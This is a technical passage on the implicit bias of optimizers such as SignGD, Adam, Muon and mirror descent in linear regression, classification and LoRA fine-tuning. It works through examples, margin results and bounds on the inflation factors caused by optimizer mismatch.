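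Suppose there are three positive and two negative training examples. The lemma applies with $c = 4$, so the adaptive methods give every weight a magnitude of 1/4. A new example has none of the training examples' unique features, so the prediction is $(\text{label} + 2)/4$. This is 0.75 for a positive example and 0.25 for a negative one, so the classifier labels every new example positive. Gradient descent gives the informative feature a weight of 0.625 and each of the two constant features a weight of 0.125. It predicts 0.875 for a positive example and −0.375 for a negative one, so it classifies both correctly.

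This shows that the sign solution can be much worse than the least-norm solution, but not that it usually is. In the earlier one-example problem with $x = (3,1)$ and $y = 4$, SignGD ends at $(1,1)$ and gradient descent at $(1.2, 0.4)$. If the true weights are $(1,1)$, SignGD's solution predicts every input correctly, but gradient descent's does not.

*Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) shows how the best implicit bias depends on the true weights. It assumes Gaussian inputs and noisy targets, lets the numbers of examples and weights grow in a fixed ratio, and compares the exact fits that minimize $\sum_i \psi(w_i)$ for different convex functions $\psi$. If the true weights follow a Gaussian distribution and the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best $\psi$ is the square, so the implicit bias of gradient descent is optimal within this class.

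If the true weights are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the best $\psi$ at low noise is nearly flat around zero and rises steeply near 1, similar to the cap that the max-norm puts on the size of each weight. Without noise, the solution with the smallest max-norm recovers these weights exactly once there are more than half as many examples as weights. At a noise level of 0.3 (against a signal of 1), it predicted worse than the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, and the gap widened at 0.7. Fitting noisy targets exactly can therefore cancel the advantage of the max-norm even when the true weights suit it.

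### Adding gradients before or after the transformation

The lemma doesn't describe the endpoint when its condition fails. Gunasekar and colleagues looked for families of optimizers with a general description, and found one in mirror descent. This method chooses a strongly convex function $\psi$ of the weights, the potential, and applies the gradient step to the slopes of $\psi$ instead of to the weights:

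$$\nabla\psi(w_{t+1}) = \nabla\psi(w_t) - \eta_t X^\top(Xw_t - y).$$

With $\psi(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2$, the slopes are the weights, and mirror descent is gradient descent. For any potential, if training starts where $\psi$ is smallest, $\nabla\psi(w_t)$ starts at zero and stays in the span of the inputs. Among the solutions that fit the data, the one whose $\nabla\psi$ lies in that span has the smallest $\psi$. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that mirror descent converges to this solution whenever it fits the data, whatever the step sizes and whether each step uses all the examples or a random subset.

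An example with $x = (1,2)$, $y = 1$ and $\psi(w) = \sum_i (w_i \log w_i - w_i)$, whose slopes are $\log w_i$, illustrates the role of the potential. Mirror descent from $(1,1)$ keeps the logarithms proportional to $(1,2)$, so the weights have the form $(u, u^2)$. Fitting the data requires $u + 2u^2 = 1$, whose only positive solution is $u = 0.5$, so mirror descent ends at $(0.5, 0.25)$.

Natural gradient descent with the same potential follows the same path if its steps are infinitesimal. With a first step of 0.1 and infinitesimal steps after that, it ends at about $(0.51, 0.24)$ instead. A finite step moves the logarithms off the line through $(1,2)$, and later steps don't return them to it.

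The choice of potential can also affect how well real networks generalize. Varma and Hassibi cite an experiment with ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, in which mirror descent with a potential based on the $\ell_{10}$ norm generalized better than stochastic gradient descent. The $\ell_p$ norm is $(\sum_i |w_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which approaches the max-norm as $p$ grows.

Steepest descent has no such general description for the squared loss. When its norm comes from a quadratic form, as the Euclidean norm does, it ends at the solution closest to the start in that norm. This can fail for other norms, as Gunasekar and colleagues show with a counterexample that uses the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm and the two examples above, with inputs $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,2,0)$ and targets 1 and 10.

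The steepest-descent step in this norm is proportional to the entrywise cube of the gradient. A solution with the least $\ell_{4/3}$ norm must be proportional to the entrywise cube of some combination of the inputs. Mirror descent with the potential $\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_{4/3}^2$ produces such a solution because it adds the gradients and then cubes the total. Steepest descent cubes each gradient before adding, so its total is generally not proportional to the cube of a combination of the inputs. With one example, the order makes no difference because every gradient is a multiple of $x$, and so every cube is a multiple of the cube of $x$.

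### Two examples worked through

Every solution of this problem has the form

$$w = (10 - 2a,\; a,\; a - 9)$$

for some number $a$. The $\ell_{4/3}$ norm is smallest at $a \approx 5$, which gives $(0, 5, -4)$ and a norm of 7.58. We can follow steepest descent with infinitesimal steps by integrating the cubed slopes numerically. It ends near $(0.3, 4.85, -4.15)$, where the norm is 7.65. The excess is only about 1 per cent, but smaller steps cannot remove it. With finite steps, Gunasekar and colleagues found that the endpoint also changes with the step size.

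We can follow SignGD on the same data by hand. With errors $r_1$ and $r_2$ on the two examples, the three slopes are $r_1 + r_2$, $r_1 + 2r_2$ and $r_1$. At zero weights the errors are −1 and −10, so all three slopes are negative and the weights rise together. They fit the first example at $(0.33, 0.33, 0.33)$. The third slope then turns positive, so the third weight falls while the other two keep rising, until the weights reach $(2.58, 2.58, -1.92)$. There the errors are 2.25 and −2.25, so the first slope is zero. From this point the first weight falls as well, and the weights first fit both examples at $(0.33, 4.83, -4.17)$.

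The largest entry of this solution is 4.83, while the solution $(1, 4.5, -4.5)$ has a largest entry of 4.5. SignGD therefore doesn't reach the smallest possible max-norm here, although it does with one example. The gap is larger if the first step has length 3 and the rest are infinitesimal.

| Optimizer and steps | Endpoint | Native norm | Least possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, any steps that converge | (0.33, 4.83, −4.17) | 6.39 | 6.39 |
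| Steepest descent in $\ell_{4/3}$, infinitesimal steps | (0.30, 4.85, −4.15) | 7.65 | 7.58 |
| SignGD, infinitesimal steps | (0.33, 4.83, −4.17) | 4.83 | 4.50 |
| SignGD, first step 3, then infinitesimal | (−2.67, 6.33, −2.67) | 6.33 | 4.50 |

Gradient descent and SignGD with infinitesimal steps reach the same endpoint here by coincidence. The last row shows that SignGD can reach a different endpoint on the same data.

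### Muon with several examples

Muon behaves differently from SignGD when the examples have vector inputs and training observes every output, as in the model of Qu and colleagues. More examples raise the rank of the gradient, so Muon's steps differ from those of gradient descent, but from a zero start both methods reach the same endpoint.

The rows of $X$ are the inputs and the columns of $Y$ are the target vectors, so the weights $W$ fit the data when $WX^\top = Y$. The gradient is $(WX^\top - Y)X$, so its rows lie in the span of the inputs, and orthogonalization keeps them there. By the same argument as for one example, any run of Muon or gradient descent that fits the data ends at the only solution whose rows lie in that span.

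The solution also has the least spectral norm. Call it $W_F$ and write any other solution as $W_F + N$ with $NX^\top = 0$. The cross terms vanish, so

$$(W_F + N)(W_F + N)^\top = W_F W_F^\top + NN^\top,$$

and adding $NN^\top$ cannot make any singular value smaller. The conclusion of Theorem 3.2 thus extends to many examples, while two are enough to break that of Theorem 3.1.

The endpoints can differ only if the data contain less than the full output. In matrix sensing, each measurement is a single number, the sum of the products of matching entries of $W$ and a known matrix $A_i$. The gradient is a combination of the $A_i$, and orthogonalizing it can produce a matrix outside their span. Normalized gradient descent only rescales the gradient, so it stays inside the span and, whenever it fits the data, ends at the solution with the least Frobenius norm.

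In the two-example problem, Muon can also miss the least spectral norm. The inputs now lie on the diagonals of two matrices, $\operatorname{diag}(1,1,1)$ and $\operatorname{diag}(1,2,0)$, and the targets are still 1 and 10. The gradient is always diagonal, and orthogonalizing a diagonal matrix replaces each nonzero entry by its sign. Idealized Muon therefore follows SignGD's path on the diagonal, and with infinitesimal steps it ends at $\operatorname{diag}(0.33, 4.83, -4.17)$. This matrix has spectral norm 4.83, but $\operatorname{diag}(1, 4.5, -4.5)$ also fits both examples and has spectral norm 4.5. With the longer first step, Muon ends at $\operatorname{diag}(-2.67, 6.33, -2.67)$, while normalized gradient descent still ends at the solution with the least Frobenius norm.

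Beneventano and colleagues (June 2026) ask which solution Muon reaches in matrix regression but give no formula for it. Their main theorem concerns a related process that starts from an exact solution, where idealized Muon would stop because the gradient is zero. The process moves along the set of solutions, subtracting the orthogonal factor of the weights themselves. Each singular value falls at a rate between zero and the step size, depending on how far its input direction lies outside the span of the inputs. The singular values become more equal in relative terms only if the fall is concentrated on the large ones. At the solution that Muon reaches from zero, every direction lies inside the span and all the rates are zero, so the theorem describes movement only from other starting points.

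Beneventano and colleagues ran experiments on matrix sensing with random measurements, where the endpoints can differ. They compared Muon's solution with the one that has the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which tends to have low rank. In ten random problems, the nuclear norm of Muon's solution was 1.29 to 2.02 times the minimum, and its singular values were more even each time. This is evidence against a low-rank bias in matrix sensing, but it doesn't show which norm, if any, Muon minimizes.

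### Why classification is different

Under the squared loss, the weights stop at a finite point, and a detour early in training can leave a permanent mark on it. Classification usually uses a loss such as $e^{-y\,w^\top x}$, with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. This loss is never zero, so on separable data only the direction of the weights can converge, as noted earlier. Its margin under a chosen norm is

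$$\min_i \frac{y_i\, w^\top x_i}{\|w\|}.$$

If the same two inputs are both labeled $+1$, every slope is negative wherever the weights are, so SignGD raises all three weights equally at each step. A run that starts at $(5, -3, 0)$ has weights $(5 + T, -3 + T, T)$ after steps of total length $T$. Their direction approaches $(1,1,1)$ as $T$ grows, and no direction has a larger margin under the max-norm.

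Gunasekar and colleagues prove this in general for linear classifiers. On separable data with the exponential loss, steepest descent under any norm reaches the largest margin in that norm, from any start and for all sufficiently small step sizes. The least-norm description fails for regression, but a counterpart holds for classification because the weights keep growing until the early steps are negligible in comparison.

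AdaGrad is an exception because the first gradients permanently affect the relative sizes of its steps for different parameters. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of that parameter's past squared gradients, and Gunasekar and colleagues show that this sum stays bounded.

Their result for steepest descent assumes exact steps, gradients computed on all the data (full-batch training) and a linear model. Later papers remove these assumptions one at a time.

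### Approximate orthogonalization

Wu and colleagues study Muon without exact orthogonalization. The loss of the spectral margin described earlier for practical Muon depends on the small constant in its denominator. If the constant is zero but the number of Newton–Schulz rounds stays fixed, the direction can match neither the spectral nor the Frobenius margin.

For their single example $\operatorname{diag}(2,1)$, maximizing the Frobenius margin gives diagonal entries in the ratio 2 to 1, and maximizing the spectral margin gives equal entries. Normalization gives singular values of 0.89 and 0.45. Five rounds of the usual polynomial change these to 0.69 and 1.11, so the entry that started smaller ends up larger. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin with another polynomial, $\tfrac{3}{2}\sigma - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^3$, if the number of rounds grows logarithmically during training.

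### Small batches

In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, which changes the denominator in Adam's update. Suppose two examples give a weight the gradients 1 and −0.9. In full-batch training, the gradient is their mean, 0.05, and Adam divides it by about 0.05, which gives a full-sized step. With one example per step, Adam averages the separate squares, 1 and 0.81, and divides by the square root of that average, about 0.95. The average gradient is still about 0.05, so the weight moves only about a twentieth as far.

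Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied this effect in linear classification with shrinking learning rates and no $\epsilon$. Full-batch Adam was already known to reach the largest max-norm margin in this setting. Baek et al. constructed data in which all the features of an example have the same absolute value, such as $(2,2,2,-2)$ and $(3,3,-3,-3)$. Each example's squared gradient is then the same for every weight, so Adam divides every weight's update by the same number. They proved that on such data, Adam with one example per step reaches the largest Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does, if the loss tends to zero.

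On 10 random Gaussian points with 50 features, small-batch Adam ended in a different direction from full-batch Adam, closer to the Euclidean max-margin direction. By contrast, Baek and colleagues prove that Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of gradients, still reaches the max-norm margin at any batch size if the average is long enough. Signum can therefore be a poor proxy for Adam on small batches, even though both reach the max-norm margin in full-batch training.

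*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) drops the full-batch assumption for a family of optimizers that includes SignGD and idealized Muon. Without momentum, every batch produces a step of the same length, however small its gradient, so an easy batch can undo the progress made on a hard one. The paper gives an example of separable data on which training without momentum fails whenever each pass through the data uses more than one batch.

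With momentum, training approaches a margin somewhat below the largest possible one. The gap shrinks to zero as the batches grow or the momentum average becomes longer. Li, Tang and Zou also prove that variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient with a full gradient from the start of the pass, gives the exact full-batch result for any batch size, though more slowly.

### Deeper models and the learning-rate schedule

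*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) drops the assumption that the model is linear. A network is homogeneous of degree $L$ if multiplying all its weights by $z$ multiplies its output by $z^L$. Networks of $L$ layers without bias terms have this property if their activation function is linear or ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. ReLU networks are not smooth, however. The paper proves that training smooth homogeneous networks with Adam or Muon favours a margin whose form depends on the optimizer, and for Adam this is the max-norm margin. Margin problems for networks can have several local optima, and the result guarantees only that the limiting direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum.

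The result for Adam requires a quickly shrinking learning rate. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, remove that requirement, using a continuous-time version of full-batch Adam without $\epsilon$ and a learning rate proportional to $t^\alpha$. They find three regimes:

| Learning rate $t^\alpha$ | For $L = 3$ | Margin that Adam favours |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha < \tfrac1L - 1$ | below −0.67 | Max-norm |
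| $\tfrac1L - 1 \le \alpha \le \tfrac1L - \tfrac12$ | −0.67 to −0.17 | Max-norm, if the gradient's direction converges and no entry of the limit is zero |
| $\alpha > \tfrac1L - \tfrac12$ | above −0.17 | A weighted Euclidean margin that depends on the run |

A constant learning rate ($\alpha = 0$) belongs to the last regime for every network with more than two layers. The gradients shrink so fast that the early, large ones continue to influence Adam's average of squared gradients throughout training. The denominators of different weights settle into fixed proportions, and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum and a separate fixed learning rate for each weight. Early gradients depend on the initial weights, so two runs on the same data can end in different directions if they start from different weights. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no single norm can describe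 all the outcomes.

Gronich and Vardi tested the theory on three-layer ReLU networks trained to separate even from odd digits in 1,024 images. The max-norm margin was largest for $t^{-0.7}$, smallest for the constant rate and $t^{-0.1}$, and in between for the two intermediate schedules. With $\epsilon$ at its usual value of $10^{-8}$, the max-norm margin fell and the Euclidean margin rose late in training for the faster-shrinking schedules, as $\epsilon$ began to dominate the denominator, but the three regimes kept their order until the end of training.

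## Optimizer mismatch as extra update size, and its worst-case bounds

With a single example, both optimizers' endpoints have exact formulas, which still hold when training starts from pretrained weights instead of zero. Qu and colleagues use these formulas to treat optimizer mismatch as extra update size. Both optimizers fit the fine-tuning example, but one may change the weights more than the task requires.

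### Fine-tuning as learning a correction

Let $W_0$ be the pretrained weights and $(z, b)$ the fine-tuning example, with input $z$ and target $b$. Write the weights during fine-tuning as $W_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the correction. The residual is the gap between the target and the pretrained prediction:

$$r_0 = b - W_0 z.$$

Substituting this into the fine-tuning loss gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|(W_0 + \Delta)z - b\|_2^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta z - r_0\|_2^2.$$

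The right-hand side is the loss for learning a weight matrix $\Delta$ from the input $z$ and the target $r_0$. Because $W_0$ is constant, the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ equals the gradient with respect to the full weights, and $\Delta$ starts at zero. SignGD and idealized Muon compute their steps from the gradient alone, so fine-tuning from $W_0$ takes exactly the same steps as learning $\Delta$ from zero. (Weight decay would break this equivalence, because it shrinks $W_0 + \Delta$ and not $\Delta$.)

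Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 therefore apply with $z$ in place of $x$ and $r_0$ in place of $y$. The result is Proposition D.4 of Qu and colleagues:

$$\Delta_S = \frac{r_0 \operatorname{sign}(z)^\top}{\|z\|_1}, \qquad \Delta_M = \frac{r_0 z^\top}{\|z\|_2^2}.$$

In the earlier pretraining example, $x = (3,1)$ and $y = 4$, which SignGD fits with $(1,1)$ and idealized Muon fits with $(1.2, 0.4)$. The fine-tuning example is $z = (1,3)$ and $b = 6$.

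| Pretraining optimizer | $W_0$ | $r_0$ | SignGD's correction | Muon's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignGD | (1, 1) | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.6) |
| Idealized Muon | (1.2, 0.4) | 3.6 | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.36, 1.08) |

All four corrections fit the new example. The pretrained weights affect them only through the residual, so the corrections in the second row are 1.8 times those in the first.

### The smallest budget that allows an exact fit

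An update budget $\rho$ limits the size of the correction in a stated norm. Proposition D.5 gives the lowest loss any correction can reach within this budget.

Under a max-norm budget, we can choose each row of $\Delta$ separately, and by the argument used for SignGD, output $i$ can change by up to $\rho\|z\|_1$. The lowest loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{E}_{\max}(\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(|(r_0)_i| - \rho\|z\|_1\big)_+^2,$$

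where the subscript $+$ replaces negative values by zero. Under a spectral budget, $\Delta z$ can be any vector of length up to $\rho\|z\|_2$. The best choice points straight at $r_0$, which gives

$$\mathcal{E}_2(\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|r_0\|_2 - \rho\|z\|_2\big)_+^2.$$

The two budgets distribute the remaining error differently. Suppose $z = (1,3)$ and the two outputs have residual $(4,2)$. A max-norm budget of 0.5 lets each output change by up to 2, which fits the second output exactly and leaves the first short by 2. A spectral budget of 1 lets the output vector change by a length of up to 3.16, but fitting both outputs requires 4.47, so the best correction leaves each output short by 29 per cent.

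The loss reaches zero at the budgets

$$\rho_S = \frac{\|r_0\|_\infty}{\|z\|_1}, \qquad \rho_M = \frac{\|r_0\|_2}{\|z\|_2}.$$

These are the max-norm of $\Delta_S$ and the spectral norm of $\Delta_M$, so each optimizer's correction is as small as possible in its native norm. Corollary D.6 gives the size of each correction in the other optimizer's norm:

$$\|\Delta_M\|_{\max} = \frac{\|r_0\|_\infty\|z\|_\infty}{\|z\|_2^2}, \qquad \|\Delta_S\|_2 = \frac{\sqrt{\|z\|_0}\,\|r_0\|_2}{\|z\|_1}.$$

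Here $\|z\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of $z$, and $\|z\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries. In the first row of the table, SignGD's correction has a max-norm of 0.5 and Muon's has 0.6. A max-norm limit between these values allows SignGD's correction but not Muon's. If we scaled Muon's correction down to a max-norm of 0.5, it would remove 1.67 of the residual of 2.

Neither update rule contains a budget of this kind. *LoRA-Muon* (Cesista, Simal and colleagues, 2026) describes steepest descent as the best first-order step whose norm is at most the learning rate. The learning rates over a run therefore add up to a cap on the correction, but in the fine-tuning optimizer's native norm. Corollary D.6 needs a cap in the pretraining optimizer's native norm, which fine-tuning does not supply. That cap would have to come from a limit on how much change in that norm the pretrained weights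 can tolerate. Without such a limit, both optimizers fit the fine-tuning example exactly, so the larger correction does not increase the error on that example. Any harm has to appear elsewhere, for example as damage to the earlier task.

### The inflation factor does not depend on the pretrained weights

The inflation factor is the size of the mismatched optimizer's correction divided by the smallest size that fits. There is one for each norm:

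$$\kappa_{\max}(z) = \frac{\|z\|_1\|z\|_\infty}{\|z\|_2^2}, \qquad \kappa_2(z) = \frac{\sqrt{\|z\|_0}\,\|z\|_2}{\|z\|_1}.$$

The first describes Muon fine-tuning an Adam-pretrained model, and the second describes Adam (in the form of SignGD) fine-tuning a Muon-pretrained one. For $z = (1,3)$, they are 1.2 and 1.12. Both are at least 1, and they equal 1 exactly when all nonzero entries of $z$ have the same absolute value, because then $\operatorname{sign}(z)$ and $z$ point in the same direction and the two corrections coincide.

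The residual cancels, which removes the dependence on $W_0$, so both rows of the table have the same inflation factors even though different optimizers produced their starting weights. The pretraining optimizer matters only when we choose which norm to use. If we knew the weights $(1,1)$ but not how they were trained, we could not use the formulas to determine whether SignGD or Muon was better for fine-tuning.

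In this model, then, an Adam-pretrained network is assumed to need corrections with a small max-norm, and a Muon-pretrained network corrections with a small spectral norm. Under that assumption, switching optimizers for fine-tuning can never help, whichever one was used for pretraining. The results for language models are less symmetrical. Li and colleagues found that AdamW was consistently better than Muon for fine-tuning AdamW-pretrained models, but that neither optimizer was consistently better for Muon-pretrained ones.

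### A stand-in for LoRA

Qu and colleagues next ask whether LoRA reduces the inflation. Ordinary LoRA does not help in the one-example model, because its rank limit excludes neither correction. $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_M$ both have rank one, as do the solutions from zero, so a rank-one adapter $BA$ can represent either correction exactly.

They therefore replace LoRA with a simpler model. The matrix $A$, with $r$ rows, stays fixed, and training changes only $B$, starting from zero:

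$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad u = Az, \qquad L(B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|Bu - r_0\|_2^2.$$

(The rank $r$ and the residual $r_0$ are unrelated.) The loss has the same form as before, but the input is now the vector $u$, which has $r$ entries. Provided that $u$ is not zero, the endpoints follow at once:

$$B_S = \frac{r_0 \operatorname{sign}(u)^\top}{\|u\|_1}, \qquad B_M = \frac{r_0 u^\top}{\|u\|_2^2}.$$

The smallest budgets and the inflation factors are also the earlier ones with $u$ in place of $z$.

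Freezing $A$ is a simplification that practitioners also use. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) proposes fixing $A$ as a random orthogonal matrix and training only $B$, and reports that this can improve generalization. *IPA* (2025) compares LoRA adapters trained on different tasks and finds that even a trainable $A$ acts mainly as a random projection of the input, with most of the adaptation to the task happening in $B$. Neither result guarantees that a trainable $A$ stays fixed under the optimizers in the toy model. The gradient for $A$ is zero at the first step because $B$ is zero, but after that SignGD and idealized Muon both give $A$ full-length steps, however small its gradient is.

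### The bounds of Qu and colleagues

Proposition D.8 bounds both factors by the rank. The sum of the absolute entries of $u$ is at most the number of nonzero entries times the largest one, and the square of the largest entry is at most the sum of all the squares. Together these give

$$\kappa_{\max}(u) \le \|u\|_0 \le r.$$

The Euclidean length of a vector is never more than the sum of its absolute entries, so

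$$\kappa_2(u) \le \sqrt{\|u\|_0} \le \sqrt{r}.$$

If $r = 1$, then $u$ is a single number and $Bu = r_0$ has only one solution, $B = r_0/u$. $B_S$ and $B_M$ are therefore equal, both factors are 1, and the mismatch disappears. If $A$ is the identity matrix $I$, then $u = z$ and $r = n$, and the formulas are those for full fine-tuning.

Qu and colleagues read these bounds as a formal version of their claim that LoRA mitigates mismatch, because the worst-case inflation grows with the rank, from none at $r = 1$ to that of full fine-tuning at $r = n$. How well the bounds support the claim depends on how close the real factors come to them. The paper doesn't examine this, but short calculations from its formulas can show it.

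### The exact worst cases

The max-norm bound combines two inequalities. The first is an equality only if all the nonzero entries of $u$ have the same size, and the second only if $u$ has a single nonzero entry. Both are equalities only when $\|u\|_0 = 1$, so the factor never reaches $r$ for any rank above 1.

To find the true maximum, scale $u$ so that its largest entry is 1 and take all entries as positive. For a given sum of the other entries, the sum of squares in the denominator is smallest when those entries are equal. The worst input therefore has the form $(1, a, \dots, a)$, with factor

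$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{1 + (r-1)a}{1 + (r-1)a^2}.$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $(r-1)a^2 + 2a - 1 = 0$, whose positive solution is $a = 1/(1+\sqrt{r})$. The maximum is

$$\max_u \kappa_{\max}(u) = \frac{1 + \sqrt{r}}{2}.$$

For $r = 4$, the worst input is $(1, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. The absolute values of its entries sum to 2 and their squares sum to $\tfrac43$, so the factor is 1.5, compared with the stated bound of 4.

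In *A Sharp Norm Inequality and Buzano's Inequality via Determinants*, Lara Benitez (2026) proves that $\|u\|_1\|u\|_\infty$ is at most $\tfrac{1+\sqrt{r}}{2}\|u\|_2^2$ for vectors with $r$ entries, and that no smaller constant works. The paper also notes that the inequality is a special case of one Buzano published in 1974. The only new step here is applying it to the inflation factor.

The spectral bound is much better. For $u = (1, \varepsilon, \dots, \varepsilon)$ with a small positive $\varepsilon$,

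$$\kappa_2(u) = \frac{\sqrt{r}\,\sqrt{1 + (r-1)\varepsilon^2}}{1 + (r-1)\varepsilon},$$

which approaches $\sqrt{r}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. At rank 8, where $\sqrt{r} = 2.83$, the factor is 1.72 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2.64 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. It never equals $\sqrt{r}$ for any rank above 1, and if $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero it drops to 1. SignGD causes the jump, because it changes the weight on a tiny input by as much as the weight on a large one but leaves the weight on a zero input alone. Adam behaves in the same way until the gradients become so small that the constant in its denominator matters.

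For every rank $r$ above 1, the exact worst case is larger for Adam on a Muon-pretrained model, at $\sqrt{r}$, than for Muon on an Adam-pretrained model, at $(1+\sqrt{r})/2$. The stated bounds suggest the opposite order because they are $\sqrt{r}$ for the first combination and $r$ for the second.

### Typical values

A worst case requires a special $u$, which is unlikely under LoRA's usual initialization. By default, the entries of $A$ start as independent Gaussian random numbers. If $A$ stays frozen at these values, then for any input $z$ the entries of $u = Az$ are independent Gaussians with equal variance.

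As the rank grows, the average absolute value of these entries tends to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times their root mean square. Since $\kappa_2$ is the inverse of that ratio when no entry is zero, it tends to

$$\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25.$$

It gets there quickly, with a mean of 1.12 at rank 2 and 1.22 at rank 8. The max-norm factor has no such limit, because the largest of $r$ Gaussian numbers keeps growing with $r$, but only about as fast as $\sqrt{\log r}$. Its exact mean is

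$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\int_0^\infty \Big[1 - \big(1 - e^{-t^2/2}\big)F(t)^{r-1}\Big]\,dt,$$

where $F(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies between $-t$ and $t$. Numerical integration gives the typical max-norm values below.

| Rank $r$ | Max-norm: stated bound | Max-norm: exact worst case | Max-norm: typical | Spectral: stated bound (approached, not reached) | Spectral: typical |
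|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (reached) | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.9 | 1.50 | 2.8 | 1.22 |
| 64 | 64 | 4.5 | 2.08 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 512 | 512 | 11.8 | 2.59 | 22.6 | 1.25 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 32.5 | 3.03 | 64 | 1.25 |

From rank 8 to rank 512, the stated max-norm bound grows by a factor of 64 and the typical value by a factor of 1.7. The typical spectral factor barely changes. If this inflation explained why mismatch gets worse at higher LoRA ranks, we'd expect a slow deterioration when Muon fine-tunes an Adam-pretrained model and almost none when Adam fine-tunes a Muon-pretrained model.

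The spectral factor is closely related to a quantity from earlier work on sign-based training. *signSGD* (2018) defines the density of a vector $v$ with $d$ entries as

$$\phi(v) = \frac{\|v\|_1^2}{d\,\|v\|_2^2},$$

which is 1 if all entries have the same size and close to 0 if one entry dominates. When $u$ has no zero entries, $\kappa_2(u) = 1/\sqrt{\phi(u)}$. The paper found that gradients stayed dense throughout the training of ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network. For a single example, the density of the gradient is the density of the error times the density of the input, so a dense gradient would imply a dense input and a small $\kappa_2$. Training gradients combine many examples, however, so this is only indirect evidence about the inputs to a layer. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) warns against assuming a lower limit on the density of gradients everywhere and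 treats its effect as an empirical question. The same caution applies to $z$ and $u$.

### Whether the stand-in shows that LoRA helps

A smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller inflation factor. The factor depends on $z$ in full fine-tuning and on $u = Az$ in the adapter stand-in, and the entries of $u$ can be more uneven than those of $z$. For example, let $z = (1,1,1)$ and let $A$ have the rows $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$. Full fine-tuning has a factor of 1 in both norms because all entries of $z$ are equal. The stand-in has a lower rank, but $u = (1,2)$, so its factors are 1.2 and 1.05.

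With a frozen Gaussian $A$, the outcome depends on how even the input is. If $z$ has 4,096 entries and the adapter has rank 8, the typical factors under LoRA are 1.50 and 1.22 for every $z$.

| Input $z$ | Max-norm factor, full fine-tuning | Spectral factor, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All entries the same size | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian entries | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| Worst case for the max-norm | 32.5 | 1.40 |

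LoRA raises both factors for the first input. It halves the max-norm factor for the second and cuts it about 20-fold for the third, while the spectral factor falls only slightly in both cases. The stand-in therefore supports the claim that LoRA reduces mismatch for inputs with a few dominant entries, mainly when Muon fine-tunes an Adam-pretrained model, but not for inputs in general.

### The size of B and the size of the weight change

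The budgets in Proposition D.8 limit $B$, but the change to the model's weights is the product $BA$. Doubling $A$ and halving $B$ leaves $BA$ unchanged but halves the budget required for $B$. Cesista and colleagues stress that many pairs of factors give the same product, and they conclude that a good optimizer should depend on the change to the weights, not on the choice of factors.

The inflation factor is a ratio, so this particular rescaling doesn't change it, but rotating the rows of $A$ can. For $z = (3,1)$, choosing $A = I$ gives $u = (3,1)$ and a max-norm factor of 1.2. If $A$ has the rows $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$ instead, then $u = (10, 0)$ and the factor is 1. Both choices allow the same set of weight changes, so the difference comes entirely from the coordinates.

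Anson, Houghton and Milsom (2026), in *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters*, make the corresponding criticism of LoRA training in practice. Applying Muon to $B$ and $A$ separately, as Qu and colleagues do in their experiments, ignores the geometry of the whole layer and makes the update depend on how one writes the adapter. Their own method and that of Cesista and colleagues both aim for a steepest-descent step on the product. (Cesista and colleagues call their method LoRA-Muon, a name that Qu and colleagues use for Muon applied to each factor.)

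Measuring $BA$ instead of $B$ can reverse the comparison between the optimizers. Suppose $z = (3,1)$ as before, the residual is 6, and $A$ has rows $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, so $u = (2,4)$.

| Optimizer | $B$ | Max-norm of $B$ | $BA$ | Max-norm of $BA$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignGD | (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Idealized Muon | (0.6, 1.2) | 1.2 | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.8 |

SignGD finds the $B$ with the smallest max-norm, but Muon produces the smaller change to the weights, even in SignGD's native norm.

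This reversal is typical for a wide, frozen Gaussian $A$. Each row of $A$ splits into a part along $z$ and a part perpendicular to it. The parts along $z$ contribute $r_0 z^\top/\|z\|_2^2$ to both optimizers' weight changes, and this alone fits the example. If the entries of $A$ have variance 1, then for each unit of residual the perpendicular parts add entries of typical size $\sqrt{r}/\|u\|_1$ under SignGD and $1/\|u\|_2$ under Muon. Their ratio is $\kappa_2(u)$, about 1.22 at rank 8. When $z$ has far more entries than the adapter has rows, the perpendicular parts dominate unless most of $z$'s size is in a few entries. SignGD's weight change is then usually larger in both norms. On this measure Muon has no disadvantage under LoRA, even when the max-norm is what matters. This agrees with the conclusion of Qu and colleagues, but the argument does not use the bound $r$.

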